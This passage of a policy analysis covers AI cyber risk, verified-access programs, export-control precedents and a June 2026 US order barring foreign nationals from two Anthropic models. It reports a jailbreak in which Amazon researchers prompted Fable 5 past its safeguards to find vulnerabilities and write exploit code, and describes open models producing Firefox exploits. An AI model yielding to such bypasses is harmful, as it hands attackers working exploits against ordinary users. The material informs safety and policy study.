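| General | May 2026 | Average of leading models since January | 4 months |
| Cyber | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Cyber | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months, or about 4 at release |
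| General | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days, or 64 at release |

The July estimate comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that the cyber gap, 6–10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI's second method of comparison gave the same result, according to The Decoder.

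All these figures could be too low if open-weight developers train their models for well-known tests more than closed developers do, since such training can raise scores more than it raises ability on unfamiliar work. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2 lower than a lag of a few months might suggest. It judged that the model probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at release, but was still "significantly less capable" than the best closed American models.

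However, an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the job. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Although Anthropic had a better model, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. If a victim loaded a web page, the attacker could read files and steal saved passwords.

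### The case for cost and delay

People can accept nearly all of this and still defend verified access if, like Ee and Kraprayoon, they see it as a way to gain time for repairs. Verification can also make attacks harder, which may stop less capable criminals even if a foreign intelligence service gets through.

Project Glasswing offers the best evidence so far. Fasano and colleagues credit the restricted release of Mythos Preview with letting trusted defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a similar model. The head start lasted from April to August or September. It may have been shorter than Anthropic had planned for, since in June the company expected many rivals to reach this level within six to twelve months, but one did so in about two months.

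Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the repair. As a hypothetical example, suppose organizations repair 2% of their remaining dangerous flaws each week. After 18 weeks, roughly the time between the announcements of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, they would have repaired 30%. Ten more weeks of delay would raise this to 43%. Repairing 10% each week would help much more, fixing 85% in the original 18 weeks.

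The Firefox experiment shows that fixes can also help attackers, because a published fix reveals where the flaw was. When many flaws are discovered in a short time, many fixes follow, and each one puts anyone who updates late at risk. A hospital in country C with two overworked technicians could be worse off for a while, even though its software is getting safer.

A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who has long followed open models, saw it as the moment when cyber risks from AI began to materialize. He also thought the strain on emergency response teams looked like "the system working", since more people were trying to repair the internet. The number of disclosures alone can't show whether defenders or attackers were ahead, because it would rise if either group were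 finding more flaws.

Some of the delay would exist without identity checks. The main reason attackers cannot copy Mythos 5 is that Anthropic keeps its parameters on servers it controls. Verification adds protection only against people who would otherwise use the hosted model, so its effect is the difference between what they can do with that model and with the best alternative. That difference shrinks whenever a strong open-weight model appears and grows when a provider releases a better closed one.

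A provider that is strict about who may write exploits but careless about bulk accounts could undermine its own verified-access program. If Anthropic is right that copying through false accounts helped Chinese companies catch up, every reseller it fails to stop shortens the head start that its verified tiers are meant to protect.

To test whether verification adds cost and delay, investigators could track what criminals pay for a login with relaxed safeguards. A price well above that of an ordinary account would suggest that such logins are scarce and useful, while a low price would suggest that verification is easy to evade or that attackers are content with GLM-5.3. Police and security firms could also record which models they find in real attacks, though the model can be hard to identify. Axios reported that the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack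 on Taiwan's government, but an agent is the software around a model, so the finding alone does not show which model was used.

The most useful measure would be the share of flaws found with restricted models that users had repaired before an open-weight model could exploit them. Researchers could compare software whose maintainers had early access with similar software whose maintainers did not. If attackers later broke into the first group less often, early access probably helped. Researchers should also break the results down by country, because most of the early partners were American. A delay that gives a bank in New York time to repair its systems may not help the hospital in country C if the hospital first hears of the flaw when the fix is released and the attacks begin.

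## What older export controls teach about licensing people and knowledge

Long before AI companies began deciding which foreigners could have dangerous technology, governments did so through export controls, the rules on which goods, software and knowledge may leave a country. These controls also work mainly by making technology slower and more expensive to get, since a determined state can often buy elsewhere or build its own. They offer AI providers some useful methods, but little evidence that those methods prevent harm.

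### From a listed item to a license

Suppose an American company wants to send the tester in country B a program that controls break-in tools remotely. The company first looks for the program on the Commerce Control List, where each controlled item has a code and a technical description. It then checks the destination, because an item that can go freely to Canada may need a license for China. It also has to check the recipient against government lists of restricted firms and people, and consider how the recipient will use the program. Even an unlisted item can need a license if the buyer or intended use is suspicious, which officials call a catch-all control.

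The company may be able to use a license exception, a standing permission for exports that meet certain conditions. Otherwise it applies for a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls. BIS can refuse the application, approve it, or attach conditions. The company must keep records of the export for five years. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and BIS can ban a violator from exporting.

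AI access programs have rough equivalents for most of these steps, but not for the penalties, which can include prison for lying to BIS. A person who lies to OpenAI mainly risks losing an account.

An export can be a shipment or an electronic transmission. According to the University of Oregon's *Export Controls Definitions*, a re-export is a transfer of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. American rules would therefore still apply if the tester's firm forwarded the program to a branch in country D.

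BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Releasing object code, the compiled form that a computer runs, does not count. A firm outside the United States could make a deemed re-export by showing American source code to an employee from a third country.

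### Who counts as a foreign person

Under the US dual-use rules, almost everyone without US citizenship is a foreign person unless they are a permanent resident (green card holder) or a "protected" person, such as a refugee or someone with asylum. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* lists students, tourists, researchers, airline crew and diplomats as examples of foreign persons. An engineer on a work visa may therefore need a license when a green card holder from the same country, working in the same laboratory, does not.

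The visa holder needs a license only if sending the same technology to that person's country would require one. For someone with several nationalities, the country of most recent citizenship or permanent residence generally counts. American arms-export rules are stricter. They count every citizenship a person holds or has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. An engineer who gave up Chinese citizenship to become Canadian is Canadian under the dual-use rules but both Chinese and Canadian under the arms rules. An AI provider that copied either approach would need a person's citizenship history, which a single passport does not show.

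A license application covers only one person, and BIS returns any that names more. The employer must supply the person's passport, visa and work permit, along with a résumé that covers military service and explains any gaps in employment. The employer must also state where it will release the technology, how it will keep unauthorized colleagues from accessing it, and what the person will do with it, in more specific terms than "for research purposes."

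If BIS approves the license, the foreign person must agree in writing not to pass the technology on without permission. The employer usually reports once a year on the person's job and immigration status. The license ends if the person loses the visa or the right to work.

This is far more thorough than Anthropic's Red Team Access, where an approved firm can add up to 75 people without a new application. A firm with 30 foreign engineers might have to file 30 applications with BIS. The extra paperwork would help catch someone with a false career history or undisclosed military ties, but BIS still has to guess whether a person with a clean record will misuse the technology.

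### Intrusion software and the researchers it caught

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items to control. Its decisions need consensus, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, and each state applies the lists through its own law.

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added tools for breaking into computers to its control list, partly because companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. The new entries covered systems for commanding and delivering "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it. A security researcher who emailed a foreign company a working exploit for a flaw in its product could have been exporting controlled technology.

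In May 2015, BIS proposed matching American rules and received almost 300 comments. According to its later final rule, in the Federal Register (2022), commenters' main complaints were that the entries covered far more than intended, that licensing would burden legitimate security work, and that the control on development technology could cripple research. The law firm Steptoe called the delay that followed exceptional, because the United States normally adopts Wassenaar changes within a few months.

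The US government abandoned its draft and renegotiated the control entries. In December 2017 the Wassenaar states narrowed them to focus on "command and control" tools and exempted technology that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack. BIS issued a new rule in October 2021. It took effect in March 2022, and BIS revised it that May.

The American rule includes an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which allows exports to most destinations without a license. Exporters cannot use it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission. Anthropic and OpenAI set a similar condition for penetration testers. The weakness in both cases is that the seller usually has to take the buyer's word about a system it cannot see.

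ACE also excludes many government users in a group of countries that the US government considers risky, and people acting for those governments. One company objected that researchers would have to check a foreign bug hunter's government ties before talking to them. BIS kept the restriction because governments could otherwise get the tools through private individuals. If country B were in that group, the tester might receive a tool without a license to test a private bank but not to test the defence ministry.

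Small drafting choices mattered. BIS had accidentally made the exception too generous to government users in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan (Arnold & Porter, 2022). Exporters could also have added encryption to a hacking tool and shipped it under a separate exception for encryption products, so BIS put the same ban on unauthorized use in both exceptions.

The 2021 rule drew only 12 comments. The 2017 changes had probably answered many of the original objections, though DLA Piper (2021) still thought ACE depended so heavily on the facts of each case that it would help with only a narrow set of exports. One commenter called BIS's estimate of compliance costs, $2,520 a year, far too low, but nobody supplied a better figure.

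Companies made 980 shipments in 2020 under the existing categories that the rule affected, and BIS expected 120 of them, about one in eight, to need a license under the new terms. BIS's published numbers don't measure how many attacks the controls prevented or how much research they discouraged.

Commercial spyware is a discouraging precedent. Israel does not belong to Wassenaar but applies similar controls, and its defence ministry licensed exports of Pegasus, the phone spyware made by NSO Group. Researchers later found Pegasus on the phones of journalists and activists in several countries. The ministry knew who the customers were, but licensing did not stop approved governments from choosing the wrong targets, or Israel from accepting that risk.

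### Europe's rules follow location more than nationality

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation requires a license to export listed items. Under a catch-all clause, an exporter also needs a license for an unlisted cyber-surveillance tool if its national authority warns that a buyer may use the tool for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that discovers such a risk through its own checks must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a license.

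The clause makes harm to people in another country a reason to stop a sale, which helps the dissident whose government wants spyware. It would help the hospital in country C less, because it does not target ordinary criminal attacks.

EU export controls depend more on a foreign collaborator's location than on their citizenship. Making controlled technology available online to someone outside the EU is an export. Showing it to a Chinese colleague who lives in Berlin generally is not, though doing the same in Boston might be a deemed export under US law. A narrower EU rule covers technical help for visitors from outside the EU when it relates to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

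National authorities decide on licenses, so a common rule can still produce very different results. Greece later acknowledged that it had licensed exports of Predator, another phone spyware product, to Madagascar in late 2021, after the new regulation took effect.

The regulation remains in force, and in September 2026 the European Commission updated its list to match decisions that Wassenaar and two other export-control groups had taken in 2025. The additions include chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Some of the additions came from commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar beyond the agreed decisions.

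### Pathogens, and the people who handle them

Biology has separate controls on what crosses borders and who may work in a laboratory. The Australia Group coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. It began in 1985, after a UN investigation found that Iraq had obtained chemicals and equipment from several Western states. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes the group's five common lists, which include human, animal and plant pathogens, biological equipment, and related software and technology.

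If the virologist in country B orders a listed virus or a large fermenter from a member state, the supplier may need a license. The supplier may also need one to send unpublished instructions for making a listed item. Published research is generally exempt, so the virologist can read a journal article without approval.

Members also follow a "no undercut" policy. If one member refuses an export, the others are supposed to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. AI companies have no public equivalent. If Anthropic rejects the virologist for a good reason, OpenAI may not know when it receives the same application.

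The group's members are 42 countries and the EU. Russia is not a member. Brockmann notes that the group has agreed on list changes more consistently than the other export-control groups. Critics still find it slow because it meets at most twice a year and needs consensus. Countries can follow its rules without joining, as Albania and Montenegro began to do in 2025.

The US select-agent rules govern people who work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins inside the country. The laboratory must register, and the FBI checks each person who will have access, normally every three years. The rules bar convicted felons, some others, and nationals of countries that the US government lists as state sponsors of terrorism, unless those nationals are US permanent residents. Other foreign nationals, such as visiting virologists, can pass the check.

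In a 2010 study, Dias and colleagues measured how American research on anthrax and Ebola changed after these rules tightened in 2002. The numbers of papers and researchers grew, helped by a surge in biodefense funding. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased in Ebola research but fell in some anthrax research. But each million dollars of funding produced far fewer papers, which Dias and colleagues interpreted as a two- to fivefold rise in the cost of the work. The sudden increase in funding, rather than the checks, may explain some of that rise.

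Nobody has comparable evidence of how many attacks the rules prevented. In the best-known case, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist with legitimate access to anthrax bacteria, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Ivins died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the case shows how much a background check can miss, because confirming Ivins's name and employer would have made him look safer.

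### From cloud customers to the chips they rent

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities. This is the closest American precedent for checking the users of an online service, but as far as the public record shows, the proposal was never adopted. Crowell & Moring (2024) traces the idea to two executive orders, one from 2021 on malicious cyber activity and one from 2023 on AI.

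Each cloud company would have written a Customer Identification Program to determine which customers were foreign and confirm who they were. The National Law Review compares this to the records banks keep on their clients. Companies would also have reported foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A foreign researcher who passed the check could still have rented servers.

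The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still not final in March 2025, more than a year after publication. There are therefore no results to show whether criminals would have moved to careless resellers, as users barred from Claude did.

In November 2026 BIS instead used its control over chips to restrict the remote services that run on them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to foreign data centers that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. Data centers must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

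The BIS interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on November 19 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also applies to data centers that already have their chips, which have 90 days to get a license if they want to keep serving customers covered by the rule. American export law can therefore impose conditions on a service long after the hardware has been exported.

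However, the rule depends on how much computing is used and where a company is headquartered. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented American chips. An attacker who needs one exploit probably uses too little computing power for the rule to apply, and may not work for a company at all.

The table shows where each measure stood at the start of December 2026.

| Measure | What needs approval or a check | Treatment of a foreign collaborator | Status |
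|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar intrusion-software controls, as applied by the US | Command-and-control tools and related technology | Broad exception for security work, with limits on government users | In force |
| EU dual-use regulation | Listed items and some surveillance tools | Depends mainly on location | In force, list updated in 2026 |
| Australia Group controls | Pathogens, equipment and related technology | License from the exporting state | In force, lists updated in 2026 |
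| US select-agent rules | Access to dangerous pathogens and toxins | FBI check, with some nationalities barred | In force |
| US cloud customer proposal | Foreign customers' identities | Access after verification | Proposed in 2024, no final rule found |
| US rule on remote access to chips | Chips in data centers serving certain foreign companies | Depends on the customer's headquarters and parent | In force since November 2026 |

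### A shipment and a continuing service

In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), Hoefer, a government relations strategist, argues that export law fits AI awkwardly because it was designed for separate transfers of identifiable things. Hoefer says it is unclear whether the export would be the model's parameters, each answer, or the ability itself. The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models made this a practical question.

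A continuing service is easier to control after access is granted than equipment is after export. Once a fermenter reaches country B, the exporting state can do little except ask for an inspection. Anthropic can examine the tester's requests and close the account the same day, although closing it does not retrieve an exploit the tester has already copied.

The advantage also depends on records. Exporters keep paperwork for five years showing who received a tool and why. For a model, the most useful evidence is in the prompts, which Anthropic and OpenAI normally delete after 30 days. Keeping every prompt for five years would help investigators but would create an enormous store of confidential work.

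A stated end use is much less informative for an AI model than for equipment because a model can do many more kinds of work. A fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, but it cannot write software. A security tester might use the same approved account to analyze malware and, an hour later, draft an attack on a hospital. Tiers and classifiers restore some of the precision of an export license by limiting the types of request a user can make, but they work less well when permitted and forbidden requests use the same words.

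ACE forbids a transfer when the exporter has reason to know about unauthorized use. A provider that reads flagged prompts has far more reason to know than a company that sells a program once, so a similar rule for models could encourage providers to look less closely unless it also required them to monitor. The EU's surveillance clause has a related problem, since an exporter that checks more carefully is more likely to find something it must report.

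Export controls generally exempt published knowledge, which protects ordinary science. The exemption causes more trouble in biology, where a model may be dangerous because it can find scattered public facts, combine them and correct a beginner's mistakes. Since licensing each fact would be absurd, a useful control would have to cover the help the model gives, which the older lists were not designed to describe.

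Hoefer points out that governments designing any such control must also choose whether to restrict only models that give an adversary something new or every model with a dangerous ability. The narrower rule avoids pointless burdens, but officials need to know what attackers can already get. A rule covering every dangerous ability is easier to administer, but it would soon restrict many ordinary models.

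### The search for a common list

No international export-control group has announced a shared list of dangerous model functions. The Australia Group (2026) came closest at its June plenary in Paris, where members discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks". They updated their lists of chemical and biological items but announced no controls on AI.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions changes for lasers, cameras and parachutes, but nothing about AI models. The next plenary was due in December 2026. The United States briefly planned to control the parameters of the most advanced closed models through its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but never enforced it. BIS formally removed the rule in November 2026.

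China has published something closer to a national list. A draft from October 2026 would ban exports of technology for using AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws. The draft would add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Since October 16, exporters have had to register before sending any of the listed technologies abroad, while the government considers the draft.

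China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) excluded from its export controls the kind of access that American providers are trying to verify. MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) explains that letting foreigners use a restricted large model through an API, website or online application would not count as exporting the model's technology, but installing the model on servers abroad would. The tester in country B could therefore use a Chinese model over the internet without an export license, while the tester's employer might need one to run the same model on its own machines.

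The draft also automatically licenses open-source releases of restricted AI technology and excludes technology that is already public. This fits Khawam's (2026) point in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a model is public, export controls can work only at certain points in the supply chain. China belongs to neither Wassenaar nor the Australia Group, and Russia can block any Wassenaar decision.

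## The June 2026 US order barring foreign nationals from two models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it. The order treated the use of an AI model over the internet as an export, and China's commerce ministry took the opposite position four months later.

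### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released the two models on June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for specified exports and takes effect immediately. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reported that the letter covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside the country. That included Anthropic's foreign staff, but not green card holders.

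Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the shutdown was total because the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have wanted that result. Backlist, which collects journalists' posts, carries one reporter's account of an exchange that Friday in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the ban meant the company could not have the model out. Lutnick reportedly answered, "That's the point." One post is thin evidence, but if it is accurate, the nationality rule was a way to stop the release altogether.

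Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. Under its terms, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex, to those organizations' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted until June 30, when Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models.

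| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26–30 | No customers | Listed US organizations, including their foreign staff |
| From July 1 | The public again | A set of US organizations, with others still waiting |

### A bypass that weaker models could match

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

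Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model than Fable. If this comparison is right, a foreign attacker who used the bypass could have got the same help from models the order didn't cover.

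Anthropic ran that comparison while trying to get its product back on sale, and Commerce has not published an evaluation of its own. The test also covered only what Amazon had reported, so a more persistent attacker might have been able to use the same method to reach something worse.

Part of the disagreement comes from the safety margin in Anthropic's filters. As it does in biology, the company blocks many harmless requests so someone who gets slightly past the classifier still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic says Amazon's technique got no further than this margin. The company considers a bypass more serious if it unlocks a specific harmful ability, and most serious if it unlocks a whole class of them, which Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak. By the end of June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

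To end the standoff, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. As a result, Fable 5 now interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws in Anthropic's own test. If Anthropic's account of the danger is right, the change does little to hinder an attacker, and its main effect may have been to settle the dispute with the US government.

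Anthropic also began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft rates a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion, by Anthropic's figures. Officials had no agreed scale in June, which made it hard to judge whether this bypass, or the next one, justified a shutdown.

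### The government's reasons

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side the day after the order. He said the government had passed on the warning about Fable 5, that Amodei called the risk minor and refused to fix it, and that officials then reluctantly imposed the controls. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

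An unnamed official gave Axios a more practical reason, saying the administration wanted the model locked down until it had strengthened the government's own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic likewise justifies Project Glasswing as a way to give defenders more time, though here the defender is the government. Officials have not said how much they repaired before Fable 5 returned.

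The order also came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) in Semafor. The article relies on one person familiar with the matter. Albergotti could not establish which organization it was, how it got access, or how the White House found out. The article also doesn't specify whether the group used Mythos 5, then three days old, or the Mythos Preview model that partners had used since April. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with the company about the bypass and the controls.

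If the suspicion was correct, it explains why the government targeted foreign nationals. But Anthropic already barred users in China and had chosen its Mythos partners one by one. A nationality check would probably not have stopped a group that got past both barriers.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. When a member asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to CAISI as the office that assesses models. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler did not say what CAISI had concluded before the letter went out.

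The best argument for the order is that it was fast and got results. A public model can do harm within days, while an ordinary regulation takes months. Anthropic had declined to pause the release, according to the official who spoke to Axios, yet within 18 days it had blocked the technique. By then it had also agreed to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work with the government on future releases, according to the text of the second letter in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter doesn't specify how much say this gives officials.

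The order did not fit the stated problem, because a bypass works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and American citizens could still legally use both models. Commerce restricted access by nationality because export law gave it power over foreigners. It had no comparable power to halt a domestic release, and the president's June 2 executive order had set up only a voluntary review.

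Within two days, more than 120 security professionals and others in the technology industry asked the government to lift the order and adopt a new process for assessing AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

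Critics also suspected that a grudge motivated the order, since Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, while Sacks denied any connection. The suspicion is somewhat weaker because OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners that month at the government's request, though a request is much milder than an order.

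### Whether using a model is an export

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, which let lawyers examine the two legal powers Commerce had cited. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

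The military-intelligence rule is a poor basis for a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual grounds for worrying about foreign spies. But the firm found no precedent for using the rule against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The ban covers people such as a software developer in Canada, who is not an obvious risk for diverting the models to Chinese military intelligence.

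Is-informed letters are usually much narrower than Anthropic's, which covered everyone outside the United States and millions of people inside it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes how Commerce has used such letters for semiconductor exports to China, typically to require a license for dealings with particular buyers.

The emerging-technology provision has a different weakness. The four House members pointed out that the statute requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies a technology for control, and they asked whether Commerce had done this. Kessler later confirmed that the order had no interagency review and said that "is-informed" letters don't need the sign-off that license applications do. Even if that is true of the letters in general, this statute may still require consultation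 and notice.

Both powers also require an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* separates two claims in the letter, in which Commerce said it was controlling both the sending of the models out of the country and their "release" to foreigners inside it. When the tester in country B uses Fable 5, the model's parameters stay on a server and only the prompt and answer travel. A foreign student in Boston receives the same kind of answer and has no more access to the parameters, architecture or source code than the tester does.

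BIS has said that a release must reveal the technology itself. In a 2016 rule, it explained that theoretical or potential access isn't enough. The deemed-export rule also doesn't cover object code, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Commerce could answer that a user can copy a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. In reply, the essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering object code, which is slow and imperfect. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make an ordinary conversation one.

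Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, are the most direct evidence against the order. Mayer Brown explains that companies have relied on them for years to conclude that using software in the cloud is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June. An agency can change its position, but BIS did so in a private letter to one company, without explaining the status of its earlier position.

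Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible if the control covers something narrower than all use of the models, most clearly their parameters. Giving the parameters to a foreign engineer at Anthropic could count as a release, but controlling them would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive them.

Individual answers are a harder case. The law defines technology partly as information necessary to develop or use another controlled item, and some break-in tools are controlled items. If Fable 5 gave the tester detailed instructions for building one, that answer might need a license, as might the same answer from any other model. Commerce would then have to specify which answers it was restricting and for which countries. Its letter instead named the two models as a whole, and Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has yet requested again look like "potential access".

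The government could have used sanctions law instead. The Treasury already bans providing some cloud services to Russia, so it can more easily treat a service as something it can restrict. But the statute behind most sanctions protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### The abandoned rule on parameters and the bill on remote use

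The United States had once written a public rule for exporting models. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on advanced chips and the parameters of certain closed models (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework*, 2025). According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the license requirement applied worldwide.

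The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has since removed, would not have justified the June order because it covered models' parameters, not access to them. Anthropic might have needed a license to copy a model to a data center in country B, but the tester there could have kept sending prompts. The rule's removal eliminated the only category on the control list written for models.

Congress has considered filling the gap on remote use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS does not consider cloud computing services to be exports, and that the bill would let the agency license remote access and punish violations. Supporters were mainly concerned about chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) calls current law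 a dangerous loophole because it lets foreign adversaries use online the American chips they are not allowed to buy.

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked the power it used in June. That inference is reasonable but not proof, because legislators sometimes confirm a power an agency already has.

The bill might not settle the question for AI models even if it became law. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's analysis, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, compares the House and Senate versions. The House text extends to software that customers use as a service, which could give BIS clear authority over access to American models. The Senate text covers only rented computing infrastructure. Commerce could require a license for the tester's use of Fable 5 under the House version, but its power to do so under the Senate version would be as doubtful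 as before.

The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and in late June FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it. The bill appears to have gone no further. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Commerce does not appear to have issued a general rule on foreign access to models either, although Kessler told the House committee he expected more rules on frontier releases. The November 2026 BIS rule on remote access to chips avoids the problem by requiring a license for the hardware. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds for dangerous models under a temporary category on the control list, so every developer would know in advance whether a model was covered.

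### A lawsuit without a ruling

The only known court challenge to the order came from Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company and Anthropic customer, which sued in Washington on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion had developers in Canada and said that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

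Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, and that the model and its answers were informational materials that the government could not restrict. No court ruled on these arguments, because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

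Anthropic itself did not sue. HSF Kramer thinks negotiating may get a company faster and better results than litigation, and Commerce's withdrawal of the order after 18 days supports this. The early withdrawal also protects the government's legal theory, because a court can hardly rule on an order withdrawn so quickly. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary review. Such a threat can work even if the government's legal theory would lose in court.

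### What happened when nationality became the gate

Anthropic never really restricted access by nationality. It had its users' accounts, addresses and payment details, but not their citizenship and immigration status, which it would have needed to comply without a shutdown. Checking passports alone would have wrongly excluded, for example, a French engineer with a green card.

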